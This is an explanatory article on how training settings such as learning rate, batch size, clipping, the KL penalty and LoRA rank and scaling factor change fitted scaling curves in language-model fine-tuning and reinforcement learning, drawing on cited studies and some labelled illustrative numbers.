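# How Hyperparameters Shift Scaling Curves in Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning

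## Scaling curves and the settings that can move them

A scaling curve is a fitted function that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size or from the compute or data used to train it. Researchers fit the curve to small training runs and extend it to forecast the performance of a much larger one. Performance also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before a run starts, such as how far each update moves the model, how many examples each update uses and which changes the objective penalises. The hyperparameters, loss function, data handling and number format used for arithmetic make up a run's recipe, which is everything that defines the run apart from its size.

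The same model can follow different scaling curves under different training recipes. A setting can change the level a run eventually reaches, called its ceiling, or only the compute needed to approach it. This distinction matters greatly for forecasting, but a short run is often not enough to show which effect a setting has.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make some tokens more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the main kinds of training share one form. For each token, they take the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable and multiply it by a weight. Each update is the sum of these weighted directions. The kinds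 of training differ in where the text comes from and in what determines the weight.

Pretraining uses a huge general corpus and gives every token weight 1. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the weight at 1 but replaces the corpus with a much smaller collection of prompts and good answers, so the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model writes the answers itself. A program then compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against its tests, and the result sets the weight. If the weight is negative, the update makes the answer less likely.

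Fine-tuning data stay the same whatever the learning rate, but in reinforcement learning each update changes the model that writes the next batch of training data, so a bad setting can spoil the data as well as the update. Extra compute is also used differently. In pretraining it usually goes to training on fresh text, whereas Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used it for repeated passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems, with new answers each time.

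### One GRPO update

Much of the work on reinforcement learning for language models uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a method derived from it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a simplification of PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had introduced for games and simulated robots in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

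1. Sample a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt x, let the current model generate n complete answers, or rollouts, and store the probability it gave to each token.
3. Score each rollout. In the simplest case the reward r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Subtract the mean reward of the group from each reward and, in the original version, divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, written z here. With four rollouts of which one is correct, the correct one gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Every token in a rollout gets the same value.
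5. For each token, divide its probability under the model in training by its stored probability, and clip this ratio to a narrow band around 1.
6. Subtract a KL penalty, if the recipe has one.
7. Compute the gradient of the whole expression, take one optimiser step, and start again with the new model.

The expression that the update tries to increase is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,z_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,z_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

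Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and their rollouts, $y_i$ is the i-th rollout, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is its t-th token. The advantage is $z_i=(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group's n rewards. The ratio is $\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the probability under the model that generated the rollout, both given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise returns the nearer bound. In the last term, β is a coefficient and $D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$ is an estimate of drift, where $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t})/\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually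 the one from which training started. $D_{i,t}$ is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

Because of step 4, every advantage is zero if all n rollouts fail or all succeed, and this matters for many of the settings. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, point out that the model learns nothing from such a group, although generating it takes as much compute as generating any other.

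### What each setting does to a step

The learning rate multiplies the optimiser's step. Training wastes compute if the rate is too small and overshoots if it is too large. Rates in reinforcement learning tend to be tiny. Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and then ran reinforcement learning at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is sixty times lower.

Batch size b is the number of training examples or rollouts that one update averages over. In GRPO it equals the number of prompts times n, so the 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each in the same experiments give b = 768. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction, but each step requires more generation, so a fixed budget allows fewer steps. Less noise usually makes a longer step safe, so the best learning rate depends on the batch size, and tuning one without the other can give misleading results.

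Clipping removes the incentive to keep pushing a token's probability in the same direction. With ε = 0.2, once a token from a correct rollout has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the rollout was generated, making it more probable adds nothing to the objective, and its gradient vanishes. The same happens to a token from a failed rollout once its probability ratio falls below 0.8. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, clipping limits the incentive but not the ratio itself, which can still leave this range (updates from other tokens change the same parameters). In some recipes, clipping has almost no effect. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update after each round of generation, so the model being updated was still the model that wrote the rollouts, and every ratio was 1. Clipping has more effect when a recipe reuses rollouts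 for several updates, or when the generating model lags behind the model in training, by up to eight updates in the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend.

When clipping is active, it can affect PPO's performance substantially. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1, and 0.70 at 0.3. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39. All runs stopped after one million time steps, so we can't tell from these scores whether setting ε to 0.3 lowers the best score PPO can reach or only slows learning.

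The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's contribution to each update lowers the probability of tokens that have become more probable than under the reference model, and raises the probability of tokens that have become less probable. When training starts from the reference model, the penalty contributes nothing to the first step, and its effect grows as the model drifts. A short experiment may therefore reveal little about how the penalty's coefficient, β, affects a long run. The *DeepSeekMath* run used β = 0.04, while Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out.

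Some recipes also add an entropy bonus to the objective. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The bonus favours a more even spread, which makes the rollouts more varied. Schulman and colleagues included this term in PPO to ensure enough exploration. Variety also helps in GRPO, because a group whose answers all score the same gives no signal.

### Floors and ceilings

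The best-known scaling curves come from pretraining, and they describe loss: the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The usual form is a power law with a floor,

$$L(N)=L_\infty+kN^{-a}$$

where N is the number of parameters, k and a are positive fitted constants, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model grows. Compute or the amount of data can take the place of N. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the floor as the randomness of the data themselves, which no model can predict away. The other term estimates how far the model still is from the true distribution.

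Their fit for images of 8 by 8 pixels, for example, has a floor of 3.12, k of about 2.86 and a = 0.24. The loss is about 0.10 above the floor for a model with a million parameters and about 0.03 above it for one with a hundred million. The total loss falls only from 3.22 to 3.15, but the avoidable loss above the floor falls by about two thirds.

A pass rate, the share of sampled answers that a checker accepts, cannot follow a plain power law for long. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with ten times the compute, two more tenfold increases would take it to 0.8 and then to an impossible 1.6. Subtracting a shrinking power-law term from a ceiling fixes this, but the predicted pass rate then falls below zero at low compute. The curve also has the wrong shape, because it is steepest at the start. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in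 Large Language Model Training*, pretrained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy on some benchmarks rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

To fix this, they fit a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, which keeps predicted accuracy between 0 and 1 and gives the curve the right shape. This form fixes the ceiling at 1, which assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly (they offer a variant for benchmarks with faulty questions). That assumption is a reasonable default for pretraining, but it doesn't help when the ceiling is unknown and needs to be estimated. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues instead fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and estimate its ceiling, A, from the data.

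### Two recipes on one model

Suppose a team trains one model with two recipes. Both start from a pass rate of 0.30. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets half of its total gain within 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.62 and needs 4,000 GPU-hours for half of its gain. With invented numbers from a simple saturating curve, the team would see this:

| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
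|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 64,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A team that stops at 2,000 GPU-hours picks the quick recipe. Even with a perfect curve fit, a team that has only used the quick recipe may wrongly report that reinforcement learning can take this model no higher than 0.50. That limit depends on the recipe as well as the model.

Learning curves also cross in real experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other methods, including ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when the measure was average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when the measure was average reward over the last 100 episodes. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can lead early in training language models, but larger ones then overtake them and level off at a higher score.

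Pretraining curves have the same dependence, though it is less visible. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a footnote to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the loss in a scaling law should ideally be the loss under the best possible training method. In practice, it is the loss from one configuration chosen after a search.

### Shifted curves and untuned curves

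So far, each curve has used one value of a setting, and changing that value has produced a different curve. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give a clear example of such a shift. They trained very small language models on text puzzles and plotted the share of runs that learned a rare winning move against the number of groups in which the move could be expected to win at least once. With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning the move. Across 910 runs with twelve changes to the training recipe, the learning rate, optimiser and model size all affected this threshold, but the number of groups still predicted which runs would learn.

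A scaling curve is untuned when the researcher keeps a setting at one value even though the best value changes with scale. Some points on the curve then come from well-tuned runs and others from badly tuned ones, so the fitted slope reflects both the benefit of scale and the performance lost to poor tuning.

The clearest example is a dispute about pretraining. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be about 58 times larger under the first rule and 10 times larger under the second. Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result on two datasets, with exponents of 0.84 and 0.86, and then removed the causes of the discrepancy one at a time. Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which changed the accounting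 but not the training, lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Kaplan's fixed warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, was so long that small models were still in it, or barely out of it, when they should have stopped training. Shortening it for small models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Setting the batch size, the learning rate and one constant of the optimiser separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

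The shorter warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at low compute (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) but made little difference at high compute, which is why they changed the slope. Porian and colleagues also found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well from the tuned runs and poorly from the others, and they suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning.

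That sign is probably unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, includes a simulation of the same mistake. One fit used the best learning rate for every combination of model and dataset size, while others used a single rate throughout, such as the best one for a model with a billion parameters. The resulting laws varied dramatically. The fits with the lowest fitting error or the closest match to Hoffmann's law used a fixed rate, so a curve that fits well and agrees with an accepted result may still rest on untuned runs.

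One solution is for the recipe to specify a rule for choosing a setting instead of a fixed value. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes searching for the best batch size and learning rate at each of several small compute budgets, then fitting how the best values change with compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

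Many curves for reinforcement learning of language models come from a single run, and neither kind of rule helps much with those. Khatri and colleagues test the model every 100 steps and fit the curve to those scores, while the learning rate stays constant after a short warmup. The horizontal axis is then the length of the run, and nobody retunes the settings during the run. If such a curve flattens, the model may have reached its limit, or the learning rate that suited the first thousand steps may no longer suit the later ones. Finding out which requires another run with a different setting.

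## Learning rate and adapter settings in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can repeat them at many learning rates. These sweeps show how much the best rate changes with model size, data and other settings, and how much a fitted scaling law changes when each model is trained at its own best rate.

Most of the experiments compare two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter alongside them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapted matrix is

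$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{R}\,UV$$

where U has d rows and R columns, and V has R rows and d columns. R is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that scales its output. With d = 4,096 and R = 64, the adapter has about 3% as many weights as W. V usually starts with random entries and U with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. The rank, α and the learning rate jointly determine how far one update moves W′, which is why it is risky to tune any of them alone.

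### The best rate across model sizes

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 runs on nine dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells model services, and the four datasets came from its customers. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. The LoRA runs used rank 64, α = 32, five learning rates and four batch sizes. The full fine-tuning runs used four lower learning rates and two batch sizes.

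The best LoRA rate was 10⁻³ at every model size in both families. For full fine-tuning it was about 3 × 10⁻⁵, though it may have declined slightly in larger Qwen models. Using 10⁻³ for every LoRA run, instead of tuning each combination separately, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. The same rate was also best in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

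The finding that the best learning rate is flat across model sizes is coarse, because neighbouring rates in the sweep were about a factor of three apart. A best rate that fell by half between the smallest and the largest model could easily look constant. The highest safe rate does seem to fall with size, even if the best rate hardly moves. At 3 × 10⁻³, the highest rate tested, 38 LoRA runs failed to beat the model they had started from. Sixteen of them were runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which failed on every dataset at every batch size. The runs that beat the starting model but later became unstable were also at this rate, mostly with the larger models. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the failures to larger models having lower optimal rates, which is hard to reconcile with a flat optimum.

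The best learning rate also rose with the number of tokens per example. Over the datasets' roughly fivefold range, it rose by a factor of around 1.3 for LoRA and 2 for full fine-tuning, equivalent to about 1.5 and 2.6 for a tenfold increase. With only four datasets, the effect of token count can't be separated from that of other differences between them, but the result suggests that a full fine-tuning rate needs rechecking when the data change.

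### Schedule, run length and batch size

All of these best rates were found with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls smoothly from its peak as the run proceeds. To test the schedule's effect, O'Neill and colleagues repeated some LoRA runs on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a constant rate. At 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule was better in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.0175 nats. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two were about equal. At 10⁻³, the cosine schedule was better in all six, by an average of 0.045 nats, and at 3 × 10⁻³ the constant runs finished about 2 nats worse.

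This pattern makes sense because a cosine schedule spends much of the run well below its peak. A constant rate partly compensates for a peak that is too low, but when the peak is already as high as the model can tolerate, the decay lets the run converge. A reported best learning rate is therefore incomplete without its schedule.

Run length affects the best learning rate for LoRA in a way that it doesn't for full fine-tuning. U starts at zero, so changes to V have almost no effect on the output early on, and the same nominal rate moves the model further per step once U has grown. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the best full fine-tuning rate in runs of under roughly 100 steps, and about 10 times in longer runs. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the evidence for the higher figure is anecdotal. If it is right, someone who tunes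 LoRA on short trial runs and then trains for much longer will use a rate about 50% too high.

Studies disagree on how much the best LoRA learning rate rises with batch size. O'Neill and colleagues found that it rose by only about 17% with each doubling of the batch for the smaller Qwen models, and not at all for Llama. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found a much stronger effect when they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. When the batch grew from 16 to 128 examples, the best rate rose by a factor of 5.6 for standard LoRA and 3.2 for each of the four variants tested. The square-root rule that some researchers use in reinforcement learning would give a factor of 2.8. O'Neill and colleagues tested widely spaced learning rates, which could hide some of the increase, but probably not a factor of 5.6.

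Batch size can also change how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and that a higher rank didn't close the gap. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference matters mainly when large batches are needed for speed.

### Width, rank and α

Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula for the best rate as a function of width, the number of values that the model carries for each token between layers. The best LoRA rate was 9.8 times the best full fine-tuning rate, and both changed with width in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues describe this as a result at a single scale, although it covers models of different widths. In their own experiments, the best LoRA rate was 33 times the best full fine-tuning rate.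 This conflicts less with the Thinking Machines result than it appears to, because each of the two rates could be off by half a grid step, so the true ratio could be anywhere between about 10 and 100. Their runs were also short, at 78 to 625 steps, and Thinking Machines would expect a ratio somewhat above 10 for runs of that length.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, examine why LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. They require an update to change a layer's output by about the same amount whatever the width and rank. They replace the usual optimiser, Adam, with a simpler rule that moves every trainable weight up or down by exactly η, the learning rate. In full fine-tuning, each output adds up contributions from d inputs, so one step changes it by about ηd, and η has to shrink as 1/d to keep that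 change constant.

In LoRA, an update to V changes each of the adapter's R intermediate values by about ηd. U then adds up R of these values, with weights that have themselves grown to about η, and the factor α/R scales the sum:

$$\text{change in output}\approx\frac{\alpha}{R}\cdot R\cdot\eta\cdot\eta d=\alpha\eta^2 d$$

With the multiplier α/R, the rank R cancels and the best learning rate η falls as $d^{-1/2}$. With a constant multiplier instead, the best rate falls as $(Rd)^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the rank halves it.

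Chen and colleagues tested this prediction using learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. With a constant multiplier, the best rate fell as the rank rose, broadly as predicted. With the 1/R factor, the best rates for different ranks mostly stayed within a factor of two of each other. Thinking Machines found the same between ranks 4 and 512. The rank rule therefore has good support, at least for ordinary ranks.

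The width rule has less evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues varied the rank within one model at a time, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of width alone. Their theory implies that the ratio of the best LoRA rate to the best full fine-tuning rate grows as the square root of width, whereas Thinking Machines found a constant ratio. O'Neill's sweep is too coarse to settle this. Width rises from 2,048 to 5,120 between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, so the theory predicts that the best rate falls by a factor of 1.6 for LoRA and 2.5 for full fine-tuning. Both changes are smaller than one step of the sweep's learning rate grid.

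In theory, the tenfold ratio depends on the adapter's setup. If U starts random and V starts at zero, with a constant multiplier, the predicted LoRA rate shrinks as 1/d, just as in full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that with this setup, the best rates for the two methods were nearly the same in most of the models they tried. Practitioners could then tune the rate with LoRA, using less compute, and reuse it for full fine-tuning.

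Rank also limits how much an adapter can learn. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and used the best learning rate at every point of each curve. High-rank adapters followed the full fine-tuning curve, while low-rank ones followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The company describes this as slower learning rather than a distinct floor in the loss. Those runs went through the data only once, so they don't show what loss a rank-4 adapter would eventually reach.

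On the much smaller customer datasets, O'Neill and colleagues found little to gain from high ranks. Compared with rank 64, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8, less than 0.003 higher at rank 32, and differed by less than 0.001 at rank 128. In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. They explain that a rollout with a single final reward carries about one bit of information, so about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters.

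Studies disagree most sharply about α. O'Neill and colleagues compared values of 16, 32 and 64 at rank 64, and 32 was best every time. According to *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), 32 is far too low. Its experiments swept α, rank and learning rate together on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. As α increased, both the best learning rate and the lowest achievable loss fell. At the learning rate usually used for full fine-tuning, the best α grew roughly with the square root of the rank and was at least 256 in all four combinations of model and dataset.

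The proposed explanation starts from what happens when U and V change together:

$$(U+\Delta U)(V+\Delta V)-UV=U\,\Delta V+\Delta U\,V+\Delta U\,\Delta V$$

The first two terms on the right follow the gradient. The last term arises because both matrices change at once, and it doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. With an optimiser like Adam, the first two terms grow in proportion to αη and the last in proportion to αη². Raising the learning rate therefore increases the last term's share of the step, while raising α leaves that share unchanged.

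O'Neill's test doesn't refute this, because it held the learning rate at 10⁻³ throughout. Doubling α at a fixed rate makes the steps larger, so the test mostly confirms that 10⁻³ suits α = 32. Thinking Machines makes a stronger case against it, pointing out that if α rises and the learning rate falls by the same factor, the first steps stay the same size but V takes longer to move away from its starting values. The two settings are therefore not interchangeable, yet the company couldn't improve on α = 32 in its experiments. It is still unclear whether a large α lowers the loss in general.

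### What tuning does to a fitted exponent

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted the usual law for loss against model size, $L(N)=L_\infty+kN^{-a}$, to the six Qwen models. They first used one run per model at a fixed default learning rate (10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning), then refitted the exponent $a$ using each model's best learning rate from the sweep.

| Dataset | LoRA, default rate | LoRA, best rates | Full, default rate | Full, best rates |
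|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Leasing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Support | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Docs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At the default learning rates, loss falls more steeply with size under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. Most of that difference disappears at the best rates, where the exponents range from 0.33 to 0.41 for full fine-tuning and from 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA, and are equal on the support dataset. Compared with the best rates, the default rates raised loss by an average of 0.0048 nats under full fine-tuning but only 0.0008 under LoRA, which is consistent with the LoRA exponents staying about the same.

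The fitted floors look suspicious for the same reason. At the default rates, the floor $L_\infty$ is higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA on all four datasets, which would imply that LoRA overtakes full fine-tuning in a large enough model. But full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, and the gap was still 0.003 nats at 32 billion parameters. LoRA may catch up, but these fits are weak evidence that it would pull ahead.

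Such small losses from tuning can move an exponent from 0.51 to 0.33 because the fit estimates three numbers from only six points. A higher floor with a steeper fall and a lower floor with a gentler fall give almost the same curve over the measured range, so small errors determine which one the fit selects. For full fine-tuning on the support data, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.34 to 0.89. That interval reflects how much the fit changes when some of the six points are left out, but it doesn't account for a learning rate that is wrong in a way that varies with size. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal this problem either. The support curve fits more closely than any other full fine-tuning curve, with a typical error of 0.0004 nats, yet it moved the most.

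In a made-up example, the loss above the floor with perfect tuning is $0.40N^{-0.4}$, where N is model size in billions of parameters. A team tunes the learning rate on the smallest model and reuses it for the others, which raises the loss by slightly more at each larger size.

| N | Loss above the floor, tuned | Cost of the wrong rate | Loss above the floor, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
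| 4 | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.232 |
| 16 | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.140 |
| 64 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.094 |

The penalty at N = 64 is 0.018 nats. If the floor is 0.35, that is about 4% of the total loss, which few people would notice. But it is 24% of the loss above the floor, which determines the exponent. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the observed values gives an exponent of about 0.35 instead of 0.40.

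That calculation assumes the team knows the floor. If the team has to estimate it, ordinary least squares gives an exponent of about 0.46, and the curve seems to fall faster but towards a floor about 0.04 nats too high. At N = 1,024, a well-tuned model would be 0.025 nats above the true floor. The fit with the known floor predicts 0.034 nats, and the fit with the estimated floor predicts 0.054. The same tuning fault can therefore lower or raise the fitted exponent, depending on how the team fits the curve, but both fits overestimate the loss of a well-tuned larger model.

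This also means the direction of a change in the exponent doesn't show which models had the wrong learning rate. The drop from 0.51 to 0.33 could come from a default rate that was too high for the largest models and raised the fitted floor, or from one that was too low for the smallest models and exaggerated the gain from size. O'Neill and colleagues cite the pretraining dispute over the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws and say calibrated rates protect their exponents from the same fault. This looks right for LoRA, but their own refit contradicts it for full fine-tuning, though they do advise reading those exponents as ranges.

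### Comparisons between methods

A fixed learning rate can distort comparisons between methods as easily as comparisons between model sizes. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often reporting large gains. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

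They then compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA, using learning rates that spanned three orders of magnitude. On mathematics problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. The gaps stayed below 2 points when they tested selected variants at a fixed rank of 128 on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters.

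PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, shows how the apparent gains arise. These are the average scores, in per cent, for the billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics with a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8 | 15.5 |

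PiSSA leads LoRA by 4.6 points at the lowest of these learning rates, which is about half of LoRA's score, and trails it by 4.3 at the highest. When each method uses its own best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. PiSSA learns faster at low rates, so comparing the methods at a single low rate makes it look as if PiSSA reaches a higher final score.

Lee and colleagues trace the difference to curvature, or how sharply the loss bends around the starting point. If the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the run diverges once η exceeds 2/λ. A starting point with greater curvature therefore needs a lower rate. In the Qwen model, PiSSA's largest curvature was about 10 times LoRA's, and its best rate was about 10 times lower. The match was rougher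 elsewhere, where two variants with up to 100 times the curvature had best rates only about 18 times lower.

Some LoRA variants may still be useful. Small differences remained at particular ranks, with PiSSA scoring up to 1.7 points below LoRA at low ranks and slightly above it at high ones. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, which they didn't test. Its developers found a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. But a lead at only one learning rate is weak evidence that a method is better, especially if the lead is large.

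Similar mistakes are easy to make in practice. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* notes that people who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep the old learning rate, which is about ten times too low. O'Neill and colleagues first fully fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter model at 2.6 times the rate their own rule gives. After they corrected the rate, the loss came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's. They also compared the common optimiser AdamW with a newer one, Muon, testing each over its own range of rates. Muon reached a lower loss on all four datasets, by at most 0.012 nats. Its best rate was about three times lower, so AdamW's best rate would have been well above Muon's optimum.

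### Laws for fine-tuning data

Before these sweeps, the main scaling law for fine-tuning came from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation and fitted

$$L(X,D)=\frac{k}{X^{a}D^{c}}+L_\infty$$

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is one other factor, such as model size, the amount of pretraining data or the adapter's rank. Because the two terms multiply, a larger model lowers the whole reducible loss by the same proportion at every D. Model size usually had a larger exponent than pretraining data. The exponent for LoRA rank was far below 0.01, and on English–German translation a higher rank even made the loss slightly worse.

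This law does not include learning rate, which makes the rank result hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define LoRA without the 1/R factor, and in that case the best rate should fall with the square root of the rank. They varied the rank from 4 to 128, so by Chen's rule the best rate at rank 128 should be about 5.7 times lower than at rank 4. Unless they retuned the rate at each rank, the high-rank adapters had too high a rate and would have lost some of their benefit. However, O'Neill and colleagues used the 1/R factor and still found little benefit above rank 32, so the broad conclusion may well hold.

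The size exponent was estimated from only four models, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In some cases, the fit extrapolated poorly to the 16-billion-parameter model, especially for LoRA on English–Chinese translation. Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of sizes and an unstable pretraining run. They also acknowledge that their optimisation of LoRA was imperfect in some set-ups.

Later results from O'Neill and colleagues fit the multiplicative form. Tripling the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, and these percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. New examples helped more than repeated ones. With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest after about two passes through the data and then rose in every case, but scores from an automated judge of the customer's task held steady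 or improved up to eight passes. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed and varied only learning rate and batch size, however, lower loss generally went with better judged answers, so loss is a reasonable guide for choosing a learning rate.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

The learning rate also affects an apparent limit on pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some general benchmarks. The researchers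 call this catastrophic overtraining.

Springer and colleagues had tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for every checkpoint, so one fixed rate can't explain the result. But all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in their last pretraining rate as well as in the amount of data. To remove the difference in pretraining rate, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run.

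At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to these models' predictions on general web text the longer they had been pretrained. The gain from extra pretraining outweighed this damage at first but not later, so performance after fine-tuning rose and then fell. With higher learning rates, the decline began after less pretraining. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect.

A simple theoretical model explains why. Springer and colleagues study a two-layer linear network with d inputs and outputs that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². If someone later adds noise of variance γ² to the weights of both layers, the same feature adds about 2dγ²s to the loss. The net change is

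$$2d\gamma^2 s-s^2$$

which is negative for strong features and positive once s falls below 2dγ². Beyond that point, each new feature does more harm than good after the disturbance. A larger disturbance, like a higher fine-tuning rate, brings that point forward.

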